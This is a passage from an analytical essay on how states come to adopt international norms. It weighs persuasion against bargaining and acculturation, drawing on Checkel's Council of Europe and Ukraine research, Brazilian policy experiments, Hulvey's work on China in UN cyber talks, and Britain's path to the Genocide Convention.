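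International politics seems poorly suited to such discussions, since states share no common culture and some are far more powerful than others. Risse replies that the extent of the common lifeworld varies from place to place. Members of the European Union share much of one, and even enemies can build a little. East and West regularly exchanged memories of the Second World War in their Cold War negotiations, which he believes helped them trust one another. Unequal power is a greater difficulty. Risse grants that some states have permanent seats on the UN Security Council and that Cameroon probably has to argue much harder there than the United States to win support. When the United States does win support, it is therefore hard to know how much is due to its argument rather than its power.

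Even self-interested states may have a reason to argue. Risse points out that before unions and employers can bargain over wages, they have to agree on some principles, such as whether wages should follow inflation, profits or productivity. Neither side can settle this just by making demands, unless it is strong enough to impose its view. In his account, arguing often establishes what a negotiation is about, and bargaining then decides who gets what.

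Checkel doubts that any of this can guide empirical research. He sees no clear way to turn Habermas's concepts into something a researcher could observe, and he complains that the theory explains most outcomes by persuasion without saying how persuasion works. He adds that field researchers have often found that minds change because the speaker is appealing and the listener is open-minded, not because the argument is better. An excellent case may fail because a weak debater presents it. Checkel also rejects the view, which he attributes to Risse among others, that researchers need to study only what people say and not what they think. Researchers who did this couldn't distinguish a convinced negotiator from a clever one using arguments as a tactic.

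The objection about tactics is convincing, since motives cannot be established from a transcript alone. But the claim that the theory has no empirical use goes too far. An observer can record whether delegates answer objections and whether they ever concede a point that hurts their own side, which would at least help to tell arguing from bargaining. Still, Risse's later comments partly support Checkel. He describes the cases in his original article, which included Soviet consent to a united Germany in NATO, as "mere plausibility probes". Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, also note that the German debate behind the article was mainly about clarifying theory. According to Risse, later research turned to the institutional conditions under which arguments affect a negotiation, which is close to the question Checkel was already asking.

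### Whether publicity helps or hurts

Checkel's preference for private discussion conflicts with Habermas's demand for public discussion, and with a claim that Risse made with Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). In their account, activists at home and abroad put pressure on a repressive government, which starts to use the language of human rights to make the pressure go away, though its leaders do not believe what they are saying. But once a president has told a summit that nobody in his country waits more than three days to see a judge, his critics can quote him, and he can no longer easily reply that the rule is a foreign invention. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink argue that leaders caught in this kind of rhetorical entrapment may eventually come to accept the norm.

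The political theorist Jon Elster makes a related claim about the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". A politician who speaks in public can hardly say that he supports a policy because it benefits him, so he has to appeal to some wider good. Elster argues that having to talk this way may restrain his selfishness even if he is insincere.

Checkel doubts that leaders who say something for tactical reasons later come to believe it, because he has seen neither an adequate explanation of how this happens nor evidence that it ever does. He does not deny that publicity can change what leaders do, but leaders who never come to believe what they say are still only responding to incentives.

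James Fearon, another political scientist, has suggested that psychological mechanisms could close the gap. One candidate is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying one thing while believing another, which a person can relieve by changing the belief. This would explain how a hypocrite becomes sincere, but the change would be closer to acculturation than to persuasion, because he would have adopted the norm to relieve his discomfort, without judging the norm's merits.

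To establish the entrapment claim, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink would need evidence of what the same leaders believed before and after their public commitments. Diaries, confidential minutes or repeated interviews might provide it. The leaders would also have to follow the norm in private and after the pressure had eased. A country whose conduct improved because it elected a new president would not count, since nobody need have changed their mind. Elster's claim is easier to support if it concerns only conduct, because it would then be enough to show that politicians who had to justify themselves in public behaved less selfishly than similar politicians who did not have to.

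Checkel would have to show that private meetings change minds, and that the questions discussed there are not simply easier. Governments are more likely to leave a subject to a quiet committee of experts if few people care about it, and officials may have no strong views on such a subject. The best test would compare similar officials discussing the same question in public and in private. Those who changed their minds in private would then have to defend their new opinions outside those meetings. Checkel regards consistency between settings as a sign of real persuasion, because someone who is only pretending to be persuaded will probably give different reasons to different audiences.

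Both sides could be right, because an official may be more willing to change his mind in private, while a public promise makes it harder for him, or for a successor who never agreed with him, to reverse the policy.

### From a persuaded official to a changed policy

Persuading an official can change a state's policy only if the official has the authority to act, or access to someone who does, and stays in the post long enough to use it. In the 1980s, West German peace researchers and arms control experts exchanged ideas with specialists at foreign policy institutes in Moscow. Risse, who witnessed some of these exchanges, recalls that the Soviet specialists were becoming leading advisers to Mikhail Gorbachev. If Gorbachev had chosen other advisers, the same conversations might have had little effect on Soviet policy.

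The number of other people the official must win over depends on the political system. Risse argues that a country's institutions affect both whether outsiders can reach its policymakers and whether they can build a coalition large enough to win. Suppose a reform needs the consent of five people, each with an independent 70% chance of being convinced. The chance that all five agree is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If only two have to agree, it is 49%. Persuading a few people should therefore achieve more in a centralized state, which fits Checkel's finding that persuasion mattered more in newly independent Ukraine than in Germany.

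Even a unanimous cabinet may have too few judges to carry out the reform, or may face pressure from abroad. Checkel concedes that his focus on small groups pays too little attention to power, and asks whether persuasion in international institutions ever produces a result that powerful states do not want. If it never does, an argument's apparent success may depend on those states' consent.

The official must also persuade others under worse conditions than those in which he changed his own mind. He met the foreign judges in a small, private group, on a subject that was new to him. At home he faces colleagues who have defended long detention for years, in a parliament where the opposition is waiting for a mistake. After his year of meetings with foreigners, these colleagues may no longer regard him as one of their own. He may get the three-day limit passed only by offering the police a pay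 rise. The state will then have changed its policy even though most of the people who voted for the limit have not changed their minds.

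## Evidence of persuasion in international negotiations

To show that argument changed an official's mind, a researcher needs to know what the official thought beforehand, what happened in the meetings, and what else might have caused the change. Evidence about the meetings is often missing. Checkel's example is Martha Finnemore's research on UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. She describes the agency's staff as teaching governments new policies. Checkel admires the study but complains that it does not document the exchanges in which officials learned. In a footnote, he cites several other works alongside hers, including Richard Price's on the campaign against landmines.

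### Two committees in Strasbourg

Checkel tried to observe persuasion more directly at the Council of Europe, a human rights organization. In the early 1990s the Council set up two committees of government representatives, academics and policy specialists, one on national minorities and the other on nationality, the rules on who can be a citizen.

Checkel interviewed committee members in five rounds over five years and read confidential summaries of nearly all the meetings. He asked members about their thinking and whether it had changed. He also asked them to rank four descriptions of how they dealt with one another (coercion, bargaining, persuasion and imitation) and whether their ranking had changed.

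Bargaining dominated the minorities committee throughout its five years. At one of the first sessions, France and Turkey declared that they had no national minorities and would not consider any other view. The war in Bosnia made the subject even more sensitive, and members traded concessions but made little effort to change one another's minds.

The nationality committee began with more mundane questions, such as whether to simplify immigration procedures. In a smaller working group, its members talked freely about what nationality should mean in a Europe where the nation state mattered less. They used examples and logic to persuade one another, and it helped that the others thought highly of one of the speakers. At least two members appeared to rethink their views fundamentally.

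The evidence for persuasion concerns just two people, and Checkel says only that they "appeared" to change, because interviews cannot show what someone really thinks. The working group was smaller and less politicized than the minorities committee, so either difference could explain the result. Some of the change may also have been acculturation, since the members respected one speaker. The Council adopted conventions on both minorities (1994) and nationality (1997), so governments can evidently agree on new rules even in a field where their experts mostly bargain.

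### Citizenship law in Germany and Ukraine

Checkel also studied how two of the Council's member countries responded to its norms, which favoured quicker integration of immigrants, tolerance of dual citizenship and cultural rights for minorities. He interviewed 85 participants in the policy debates, some of them twice, and compared their accounts with press reports, specialist journals and confidential Council documents.

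Checkel chose Germany and Ukraine because they differed in ways that should affect persuasion. Germany had a settled idea of citizenship and politicians who faced public pressure every day. Ukraine had just become independent, and its officials were inexperienced and largely shielded from the public. He calls the comparison a plausibility probe, a first check on whether a theory deserves a more rigorous test.

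German law required immigrants to give up their old citizenship to become German. Churches and trade unions campaigned against this rule. In 1992, after violent attacks on foreigners, activists in Berlin started a petition for dual citizenship that gathered over a million signatures. The campaigners mostly used European norms to put pressure on politicians. When Checkel showed a draft of the Council of Europe's new treaty to the leader of a Turkish immigrants' organization, the leader was thrilled to have "additional ammunition". He already wanted the reform, so he did not need persuading.

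Most senior politicians were not persuaded either. Chancellor Helmut Kohl was still warning against dual citizenship in late 1997. Checkel found hints of persuasion only among younger politicians, including several members of Kohl's party who said discussions with immigrant groups had made them reconsider.

Germany did relax its law in 1999, and the reform closely matched what the Council wanted. But Kohl had lost the 1998 election, so different people were in government by then. Checkel also thinks Germany might have changed its law without the Council. In liberal democracies, employers and immigrant groups are usually better organized than the larger number of people who oppose immigration.

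Persuasion seems to have mattered more in Ukraine. The Soviet Union had made most major decisions in Moscow, so the new state had few officials who knew citizenship policy. Petro Chaliy, head of the citizenship department in the president's office, had been an academic who studied constitutional law and local government. His German counterpart was an interior ministry official with many years of experience in the field.

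In 1993 Ukraine set up a commission under Boris Tarasyuk, the first deputy foreign minister. It met in private for two years and sought advice from the Council's staff. Ukraine then adopted a civic definition of citizenship, which does not depend on ethnic origin, and granted its minorities considerable cultural autonomy. Most of the participants Checkel asked described their discussions with the Council as persuasion rather than bargaining, and Chaliy spoke of "changing people's minds".

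Checkel argues that a wish for protection from Russia does not explain why Ukraine adopted European rules, because much of the learning took place in 1993 and early 1994. The country was then still debating whether to remain neutral, and Leonid Kuchma had not yet become president or Ukraine decided to seek closer ties with the West. Ukraine might also have wanted liberal rules for domestic reasons, since minorities made up more than a quarter of its population. Checkel grants that this explains why it considered new policies, but not why it chose these ones, as Croatia, Hungary and Latvia all treated their minorities differently.

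His answer about timing is only partly convincing. Tarasyuk's commission existed to prepare Ukraine's admission to the Council of Europe, so its members had a reason to agree with the Council's experts even before Kuchma took office. Chaliy's memory may also be unreliable. Checkel interviewed him in 1997, and the articles Checkel cites to confirm his account date from 1997 and 1998, after Ukraine had adopted its new constitution. An official who helped write a policy may well remember it as the result of good arguments. Checkel also compared what Chaliy wrote before and after the discussions, which is stronger evidence but concerns only one official.

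The new laws also changed Ukraine's conduct less than the Council had hoped. By the end of the 1990s, Ukraine was in trouble with the Council over the citizenship of Crimean Tatars, the status of the Russian language, its prisons and the death penalty. Checkel thinks officials had little incentive to build the offices and procedures that the laws needed, because they worked in a centralized state where outsiders could put little pressure on them. He does not think they had gone back to their old views. Their isolation from the public had made them easier to persuade, but it also made it easier for them to neglect putting the laws into practice.

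Checkel reports similar findings from Alexandra Gheciu's research on NATO in Central and Eastern Europe, where persuasion worked best in small private groups and on officials new to the subject. But many of these countries hoped to join NATO, so it is again hard to separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of that hope.

### Experiments with Brazilian mayors

Experiments can rule out some of these rival explanations, because researchers choose at random who receives the information. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments with local governments in Brazil.

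The first involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. The officials could then bid for the result of a real study of such a programme, using lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they bid tickets worth about $36. Chance partly determined who saw the result, and some officials received it free.

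Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further if the study had a large sample. They gave studies from developing countries no more weight than studies from the United States. About a quarter did not change their estimates. Officials showed little sign of believing results more readily when those results confirmed their existing views, though the experiment was too small to settle this.

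The second experiment tested whether information also changes policy. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and on the studies showing that these letters work. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. About 32% of the uninvited mayors' municipalities were, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

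Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. If the invitation had no effect on those who did not attend, the average effect across all invited mayors was 0.379 × 10, or about 4 percentage points. The effect is modest, but the session was cheap. Mayors who could not run for re-election were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, which suggests that mayors did not adopt them just to win votes.

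Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked in other ways, such as by telling some mayors that such letters existed or reminding them that unpaid taxes were a problem. A recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well. Earlier studies, including one by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, had found that aid workers, bureaucrats and other policy professionals change their beliefs when they see evidence. The Brazilian experiments found that elected leaders do too, and that they sometimes act on the evidence.

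Neither experiment shows persuasion in the strict sense, because neither tested whether the mayors would accept a new norm. A mayor who starts sending reminder letters after going to Brasília presumably already wanted people to pay their taxes. The letters are also cheap and easy to introduce. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a government would accept an argument for giving up something it values.

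### China and the rules for cyberspace

Most research on China in international institutions, including Johnston's on arms control, is about how far those institutions have changed China. The political scientist Rachel Hulvey has asked whether China can change other governments' views. She studied the UN's open-ended working group on cybersecurity, which began meeting in 2019 and was the first UN forum on the subject open to all member states. China wants new binding rules based on sovereignty, meaning that each government controls the internet within its borders, while most liberal democracies prefer to apply existing international law.

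In *Developing Order Through Socialization*, Hulvey (2021) first concluded that China was persuading governments that shared its belief in a strong state. She analysed what governments said and wrote during the first working group, which ended in 2021. States that usually vote with China in the UN General Assembly were more likely to ask for a binding treaty, which surprised her because scholars expect authoritarian governments to avoid binding law. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela also repeated, almost word for word, China's argument that applying the laws of war to cyberspace would help legitimize war there. The group's final report left out a passage on these laws that had appeared in a draft.

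These governments may have agreed with China from the start. China, Russia and several of their partners had proposed a code of conduct for cyberspace in 2011, eight years before the working group met. Hulvey did not measure what each government thought before hearing China's case, and a delegation can borrow a useful argument without changing its mind. The missing passage is also weak evidence, because the group adopted its report by consensus and a few determined governments could have kept the passage out.

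Hulvey's later paper, *Polarizing the United Nations* (2023), uses a better test and reaches a less favourable conclusion about China's ability to persuade other states. She collected 1,622 speeches from the first working group and its successor, and used a computer program to score how closely each speech's vocabulary resembled that of China or the European Union. If China were persuading other states, their speeches should have become more like China's over time. Instead, liberal and non-liberal states moved further apart on both international law and voluntary norms.

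To find out why, Hulvey used LinkedIn advertisements to recruit 212 diplomats for an experiment, 141 from democracies and 71 from authoritarian states. They read a short proposal for a new legal instrument on information technology. Some versions named China as the sponsor, some listed principles of sovereignty, some did both, and some did neither.

Naming China reduced support among democratic officials by about 22 percentage points. A Canadian official wrote that their delegation would not support the rules "because they are presented by China". Listing the principles without naming China reduced support among democratic officials by about four points, which could easily be chance. Among authoritarian officials, naming China made almost no difference. Naming China and listing the principles together raised their support by about five points, which could also be chance.

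The democratic officials were therefore reacting more to the sponsor than to the text. This may have been reasonable, since an official who expects China to use the rules to justify censorship has grounds for reading the same words differently. The result for authoritarian officials is much less certain because 71 people were divided among four versions, and about 18 per version is too few to detect a moderate effect. The experiment also used a paragraph of text rather than a skilled negotiator who could answer objections.

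China and Russia have nevertheless made progress without persuading their opponents. In 2019 they won a vote to begin negotiating a UN treaty on cybercrime, with 79 states in favour, 60 against and 33 abstaining. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, according to *Combatting Cybercrime* (U.S.-China Nexus Podcast, 2025). In that episode, Hulvey describes China as an advocate for developing countries in the negotiations, so some of China's support may have come from governments that saw their own interests in the treaty. Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart judge in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (2026) that Russia is winning the contest over cyber governance at the UN, but "procedurally".

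The second working group finished in July 2025 to many congratulations. In *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, Devanny (2025) thought the congratulations were out of proportion to what the group had achieved. Finishing a negotiation is weak evidence of persuasion in any case, because governments can agree on a text while disagreeing about what it should lead to.

### How well the five conditions hold up

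Of Checkel's five conditions for persuasion, inexperience has the most support. It fits the contrast between Ukraine and Germany, the difference between Kohl and the younger members of his party, and Gheciu's findings on NATO. However, the Ukrainian officials also wanted their country to join the organization advising them. Hulvey's evidence on inexperience is weaker. She measured each government's experience by how often it had attended earlier UN expert talks on cybersecurity, and this was clearly related to its vote on creating the working group in only one of her four statistical models.

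The committees in Strasbourg and the commission in Ukraine also support the idea that private, unpoliticized meetings help persuasion. The working group on cybersecurity is consistent with this, since its debates were public and divisive, and the two sides came to disagree more. But none of these studies separates the effect of privacy from the effect of a less controversial subject.

Hulvey's experiment is the only randomized evidence on whether officials are more easily persuaded by someone from their own group. It shows that attaching an outsider's name to a proposal can reduce support for it, but not that an insider's name increases support. Authoritarian officials, the group most likely to see China as one of their own, did not clearly become more favourable when they saw its name.

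The evidence on whether uncertainty makes officials easier to persuade is poor. Chaliy faced an unfamiliar problem, but he was also a newcomer, so his case doesn't show which condition mattered. Neither the attacks on foreigners in Germany nor the war in Bosnia seems to have made officials more open to argument, although crises are expected to do so.

Checkel's evidence doesn't directly test the advice to reason with officials rather than lecture them. The Council's staff held calm discussions with the Ukrainians, but Checkel has no similar case in which they lectured instead. Some of the Brazilian mayors changed their policy after hearing a 45-minute presentation. Lecturing may do little harm when the question is whether a policy works, but more when the question is whether a government's values are wrong.

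## Acculturation: how belonging and status produce conformity

Some of what looked like persuasion in Strasbourg and Ukraine may have been acculturation, because the officials admired a speaker or wanted to join the organization advising them. Goodman and Jinks define acculturation as adopting the beliefs and conduct of the surrounding culture without actively assessing their merits or the material costs and benefits of conforming.

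### From membership to conformity

Acculturation depends on a reference group, the group whose practices an actor compares with its own and whose approval it wants. The president of the invented country that holds suspects for six months thinks of his country as a modern state, like the other members of its regional organization. A rebuke from those members would sting, but it might not bother him if it came from a government he does not regard as a peer.

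He also has to notice what the group does. As long as he assumes that every country detains people for months, he sees no different practice to conform to. Then, at a summit, he comes to believe that the other eleven members all bring suspects before a judge within three days. He may be wrong, because he hears their speeches and can read their laws but never visits their police stations.

Some of the pressure he now feels is internal. He sees his country as modern, and its detention law conflicts with that picture, which causes cognitive dissonance. Changing the law would relieve the dissonance, but so would deciding that his country faces unusual dangers, which is why dissonance does not always lead to reform. Conforming also brings what Goodman and Jinks call cognitive comfort, the ease of acting as one's role and group require.

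Other members add pressure by shaming the country in speeches, leaving its ministers out of informal meetings and praising a neighbour that has reformed. Formal exclusion is less common. Alvarez (2005) writes in *Do States Socialize?* that organizations seldom expel or suspend a member when their rules do not provide for it, though apartheid-era South Africa was a notorious exception. When Serbia and Montenegro claimed Yugoslavia's seat at the United Nations in 1992, the organization withheld some rights, including the vote in the General Assembly, and left others in place.

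The president finally has parliament cut the limit to three days. He may still think long detention is useful, since acculturation often produces public conformity without private acceptance. Goodman and Jinks expect conformity to be more likely the more important the group is to the target, the more exposure the target has to it, and the larger the group is. The president would therefore feel less pressure if he rarely attended summits, or if only six of the eleven had given up the practice.

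### Mimicry, identification and status-seeking

One way a government can conform to a group is mimicry, in which it copies what others do without much thought about why they do it. A new ministry drafting its first police code might borrow a neighbour's, including its three-day limit. The social psychologists Smith and Mackie (2015) argue that other people's responses can affect a person's own without the person noticing. They say this can happen even when the person knows that the others are mistaken and will never meet them, though it is more likely with friends and members of the same group. Their argument is about individuals, whereas many people help make a law, so it shows at most that mimicry needs neither a wish for approval nor an audience.

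A president who conforms through identification asks what a state like his should do, and follows the rule because breaking it would conflict with his picture of his country. A president who seeks status follows it because he wants other governments to think well of him, or to rank his country above its neighbours.

If no foreigner could ever find out about the reform, a president who cared only about status would have no reason to go ahead, but one who identified with the group would still have a reason. The ministry that was copying a police code would copy it anyway. How far a reform is likely to go also depends on the motive. A president seeking status might introduce a two-day limit to outdo his neighbours, while a ministry copying the neighbours' code would stop at three days because that is the limit in the code.

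### Conforming and being convinced

Unlike a persuaded minister, an acculturated one may be unable to explain what is wrong with holding people for six months, except to say that respectable countries have stopped doing it.

Persuasion and acculturation are harder to tell apart when an official uses the group's practice as evidence. Suppose the minister reasons that eleven countries gave up long detention, none of them saw crime rise, and so his country could probably do the same. He has considered the merits, using other countries' experience. If so, he should find the same record just as informative from eleven countries outside the region.

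He should also care how the eleven reached their decisions. If ten of them simply copied the first, the eleven decisions are hardly better evidence of the rule's merits than the first one alone. A minister who wanted to belong would not care, because he would be just as alone at the next summit either way.

### When shame costs money

Whether disapproval works through acculturation or coercion depends on why a government fears it. Goodman and Jinks accept that shame and dissonance influence people because people find them unpleasant, so a government's wish to avoid something unpleasant does not by itself show coercion. Disapproval is coercive when the government fears only its material consequences.

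Suppose foreign newspapers start calling the invented country a police state, several foreign manufacturers say they may close their factories there, and the cabinet then shortens detention. It may have feared losing the factories or losing respect. A researcher could distinguish these motives by asking what the cabinet would do if circumstances changed.

| Change in circumstances | If the cabinet feared for the factories | If the cabinet feared for its standing |
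|---|---|---|
| The manufacturers sign contracts that oblige them to stay, but the criticism continues | long detention may return | the reform should last |
| The criticism stops, but the manufacturers still threaten in private to leave | the reform should last | the pressure weakens |
| The criticism comes only from a country the cabinet does not admire, but the manufacturers are based there | the cabinet still has reason to reform | the criticism has little effect |

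The manufacturers' motives do not affect the answer. If they want to leave because their directors are ashamed to do business in a police state, the directors are responding to social pressure. But a cabinet that shortens detention only to keep the factories is still responding to a material threat.

The distinction is less clear if no particular investor has threatened to leave and the cabinet simply believes that respected countries do better in the long run. A rationalist could then explain any wish for esteem as a pursuit of future benefits. Goodman and Jinks suggest that, under some conditions, actors accumulate social legitimacy without calculating its exact worth. To support this against the rationalist account, a researcher could look for governments that make real sacrifices for the approval of states with little to offer them. But many cases will remain mixed, and a minister who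 fears bad press may not know himself whether he is worried about losing investment.

### Britain and the Genocide Convention

The legal historian Brian Simpson used British government files to study how Britain came to join the Genocide Convention, the treaty that obliges states to prevent and punish genocide. Simpson did not write his account to test any theory, but Alvarez discusses it, as do Goodman and Jinks. Britain had just helped defeat a genocidal regime and did not want to keep genocide as an option, yet it nearly voted against the treaty in 1948 and did not join until 1970.

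At first the British government thought a genocide treaty unnecessary because genocide was already an international crime. In February 1948 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Jowitt, added that a convention joined by only a few states might weaken the condemnation of genocide. No other government was so dismissive, and Britain's attitude began to look like indifference. In June a Home Office official described the British position as "dangerously near unsupportable". According to another Home Office minute, in July officials were trying to avoid the accusation that Britain was the only member of the United Nations that would do nothing to discourage genocide.

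The General Assembly was due to vote in December. The attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, telegraphed the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, that failing to vote in favour would put Britain in "a minority consisting of the Slav States and South Africa". He did not want Britain to line up with the Slav states against "every progressive and right thinking country". Britain voted for the treaty.

Shawcross names the group Britain wished to belong to and the one it wished to avoid, and he threatens no material loss. Goodman and Jinks conclude that officials cared more about Britain's place in the world than about the merits of the norm. That is a plausible reading of the vote, but the evidence does not fully rule out persuasion. Shawcross also expected criticism that he thought "justified", which is a judgement on the merits. Officials had little reason to debate whether genocide was wrong, since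 they all agreed that it was, but they debated at length whether this treaty was a good one.

The same pressure was much less effective when Britain had to decide whether to join. By 1952 Australia, Canada and Ceylon had joined, and the Home Office and the Foreign Office supported doing the same in a joint memorandum. They noted that 38 states had already accepted the treaty and that staying out would provide "useful propaganda to the Communists". But the United States had not joined either, so Britain was no longer alone among the countries it compared itself with.

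The main obstacle was extradition. British officials feared that a foreign government might accuse a political opponent of genocide to get him back, and that the treaty would oblige Britain to hand him over. The Home Office was willing for Britain to join with a reservation, a statement that would exempt it from part of the treaty and so protect political asylum. Gerald Fitzmaurice, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, firmly opposed this, and a Foreign Office minute of 1960 calls reservations on such fundamental articles "morally wrong and legally invalid". A norm about how respectable states sign treaties therefore helped keep Britain out of a treaty against genocide.

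Alvarez reports that the officials who eventually won the argument appealed to Britain's "international prestige". They warned that Britain might appear insensitive to the Holocaust and would be among the last holdouts, along with South Africa.

Britain changed its vote within a year when nearly every other government was on the other side, but took more than two decades to join when the group was divided. This fits the expectation that conformity depends on the size of the group. But joining was also harder than voting, because it required new legislation and affected extradition, so that difficulty may explain the delay as much as the weaker pressure does.

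### The exchange with Alvarez and Koh

Alvarez used Simpson's account to question the theory of acculturation. He wrote that people, not states, socialize. He found the theory "oddly depopulated" because it describes states as mimics that fear shame but does little to identify who does the copying or feels the fear. The British files show that, within the same government, the Foreign Office worried about Britain's standing abroad while the Home Office worried about asylum and Parliament. The two ministries probably had different reference groups. Individuals mattered too, including a Jewish member of Parliament who kept raising the subject. Britain joined only after a new Labour government reversed the policy.

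Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, and Alvarez both asked for case studies that trace how a norm reaches particular officials. Goodman and Jinks agreed, and conceded that the existing evidence showed little about how states respond to global culture. But they cautioned that Britain was a powerful, stable democracy with a deep respect for law, so other states might behave quite differently. They also cautioned that a researcher who studied how a hundred countries wrote their constitutions would find a different story in each, but could miss that the constitutions were becoming more alike.

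Koh and Alvarez also listed factors that the theory leaves out, such as a state's position in international society, its bureaucracy and its existing law. Goodman and Jinks replied that these factors affect how strongly a mechanism operates, whereas their theory is about which mechanisms exist. The distinction is fair, but it leaves the theory hard to test, since almost any failure to conform could be attributed to one of the missing factors.

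Alvarez raised a further objection, suspecting that officials rarely conform without weighing something, except in routine matters. He compared the states in the theory to teenagers following a fad, and thought the British officials would have said that they were advancing Britain's interests. Goodman and Jinks answered that acculturation does not require unthinking people, only that they think about their standing rather than the norm's merits or its material costs. The British files support this reply. When Shawcross sent his telegram, he was calculating who would be voting with Britain. But if acculturated officials can be deliberate and strategic, the theory loses the sharp contrast with cost-benefit reasoning that made it distinctive.

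Koh described acculturation as a halfway stage between coercion and persuasion, which would make it second best. Alvarez doubted that it leads to more than symbolic acts such as ratifying treaties. Goodman and Jinks accepted that both criticisms had merit but thought them too static. One of their answers is that governments learn to give less credit for symbolic gestures. The first states to ratify a human rights treaty may win praise just for signing. If they go on torturing people, the next signature brings less praise, and a government that wants as much as the first states got may have to pass a law, and later to show that its prisons have changed. This works only if other governments can see the prisons and are willing to withhold praise.

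Even a process that works may take too long to be useful. Alvarez pointed out that it took two decades in Britain. Goodman and Jinks thought another twenty to forty years might be a reasonable time to build a global human rights culture, and noted that votes for women and the end of colonial rule had spread rapidly.

Alvarez's last objections were political. He argued that a theory that relies on pressure to assimilate could strengthen the charge that human rights are a Western imposition. He also saw a paradox in using conformity to promote personal freedom. Goodman and Jinks replied that acculturation generally imposes less than coercion does, that it has helped spread norms the powerful disliked, including decolonization, and that powerful states are often late to adopt human rights law. The paradox is less serious than it sounds, because citizens can gain freedom when their government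 conforms, as when a president releases a prisoner to impress other leaders at a summit.

### China in arms-control institutions

Johnston's 2007 book on China provides some of the detail that Koh and Alvarez had asked for. Foot points out in a review that the book is about how institutions affect the individuals and groups who work in them, and how these people then try to influence policy at home. Johnston also includes cases where conduct moves towards a group's norms without any change in beliefs.

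Johnston studied Chinese diplomats in four settings: the Conference on Disarmament (the main forum for arms-control negotiations), the nuclear test ban, the Convention on Conventional Weapons, and the ASEAN Regional Forum (a security dialogue in Asia and the Pacific). *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012) reports that he chose China partly because it was new to such institutions and had inherited a hard-headed view of power politics from the Mao era. The United States was also militarily dominant at the time. A government in China's position should be reluctant to limit its own weapons, so material interest would not easily explain its cooperation.

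Between 1996 and 2001, Johnston conducted anonymous interviews with officials in China, the United States and Canada. He also looked for side payments and sanctions that might explain China's cooperation. He concluded that Chinese officials accepted more restrictive arms-control commitments because of their growing contact with others in international institutions.

Such an explanation has to account for China's behaviour over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russia and France had suspended their tests by 1992, but China kept testing once or twice a year during the negotiations from 1994 to 1996 (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*). China then signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

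Each of Johnston's three processes could have contributed to China's decision to sign the test ban. Mimicking would mean that Chinese diplomats picked up the routines and vocabulary of arms control because everyone around them used them. Social influence would mean that China signed to win approval or to avoid blame for being the one nuclear power that refused. Persuasion would mean that officials came to believe a test ban was good for China's security. China may also have signed simply because it had finished the tests it needed, so Johnston's interviews are better evidence of why it signed than the date is.

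Johnston admits that interviews on such a secretive subject have limits. Olson notes how hard it is to show that one of these processes changed particular officials and that those officials then changed the state's conduct. He adds that the book contains little about how dealing with China changed the other participants.

Johnston also discusses a case that might count against his argument, China's refusal to sign the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines. If social pressure moved China on nuclear tests, it should perhaps have worked on mines too. The other four established nuclear powers all signed the test ban, but the United States and Russia stayed out of the mine ban, so if China took the great powers as its reference group, it would not have felt alone in refusing. Another possible explanation is military, since a country with long land borders may have wanted to keep its mines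 whatever others thought.

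## Evidence of acculturation: convergence on paper and conduct in practice

Case studies such as Johnston's can show why a few officials conformed, but not how common conformity is. To measure that, researchers compare many countries over several decades. Much of this work tests a sociological theory called the world-society or world-polity approach. It holds that governments share models of what a modern state should have, such as a school curriculum and votes for women, and adopt these models because they take them for granted. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) traces the theory to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan's research on organizations, which holds that organizations copy accepted models to look legitimate, whether or not the models help them work.

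If governments build institutions to meet local needs, countries with different needs should build different ones, or the same ones at different times. If they copy, a rich industrial country and a poor farming country may set up the same ministry within a few years of each other. Convergence alone does not prove acculturation, because many countries may face the same problem at once, or one donor may pay them all to change. A good test must therefore also measure local need.

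### Science councils in countries with hardly any scientists

Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, ran such a test on the government bodies that coordinate scientific research. She found no correlation between the pattern of adoption and indicators of the conditions that would give a state reason to create such a body: many scientists, a lot of research money to spend or a serious military threat.

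The Congo, for example, created a national research council in 1963, when it reported having nine scientists in research jobs and spent 0.11% of its GDP on research. Cameroon created one in 1965, when it had 80 scientists. Both countries were poor, and neither spent much more than 2% of its national product on defence.

Finnemore attributes the spread of these bodies to UNESCO, which surveyed existing research councils in the early 1950s and later held regional conferences, published studies and sent advisers. It completed or began missions to set up a science body in 15 countries. In Lebanon, UNESCO official Yvan de Hemptinne proposed a three-tier structure in 1961 that his own colleagues thought too complicated. The director-general took a personal interest in the project because he saw "great value as an example" in it. Lebanon's scientific commission wrote its own draft law that November,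 and by February 1962 UNESCO had a text that combined the commission's draft with de Hemptinne's. Even where governments drafted their laws themselves, virtually all the documents cited UNESCO's conferences, and most largely followed the conferences' recommendations.

Some governments were slow to act. In 1967 a UNESCO adviser reported that the draft constitution of Tanzania's research council had been sitting in the Ministry of Agriculture for about 14 months. He concluded that few people wanted the council, or that those who did had too little influence. Kenya waited until 1977 to create a national body because it thought an existing East African one gave it the benefits it needed, which is how a government weighing costs and benefits would reason.

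Finnemore's figures are strong evidence against the idea that each government was meeting an obvious need, but they do not establish why it acted. An official whom UNESCO had persuaded of the value of planned research would have supported the same law as one who thought a proper state ought to have a research council. Finnemore also worked in UNESCO's archives in Paris, which she acknowledges may exaggerate the organization's influence. Archives in the national capitals might show local scientists lobbying for a council before any adviser arrived.

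### Votes for women

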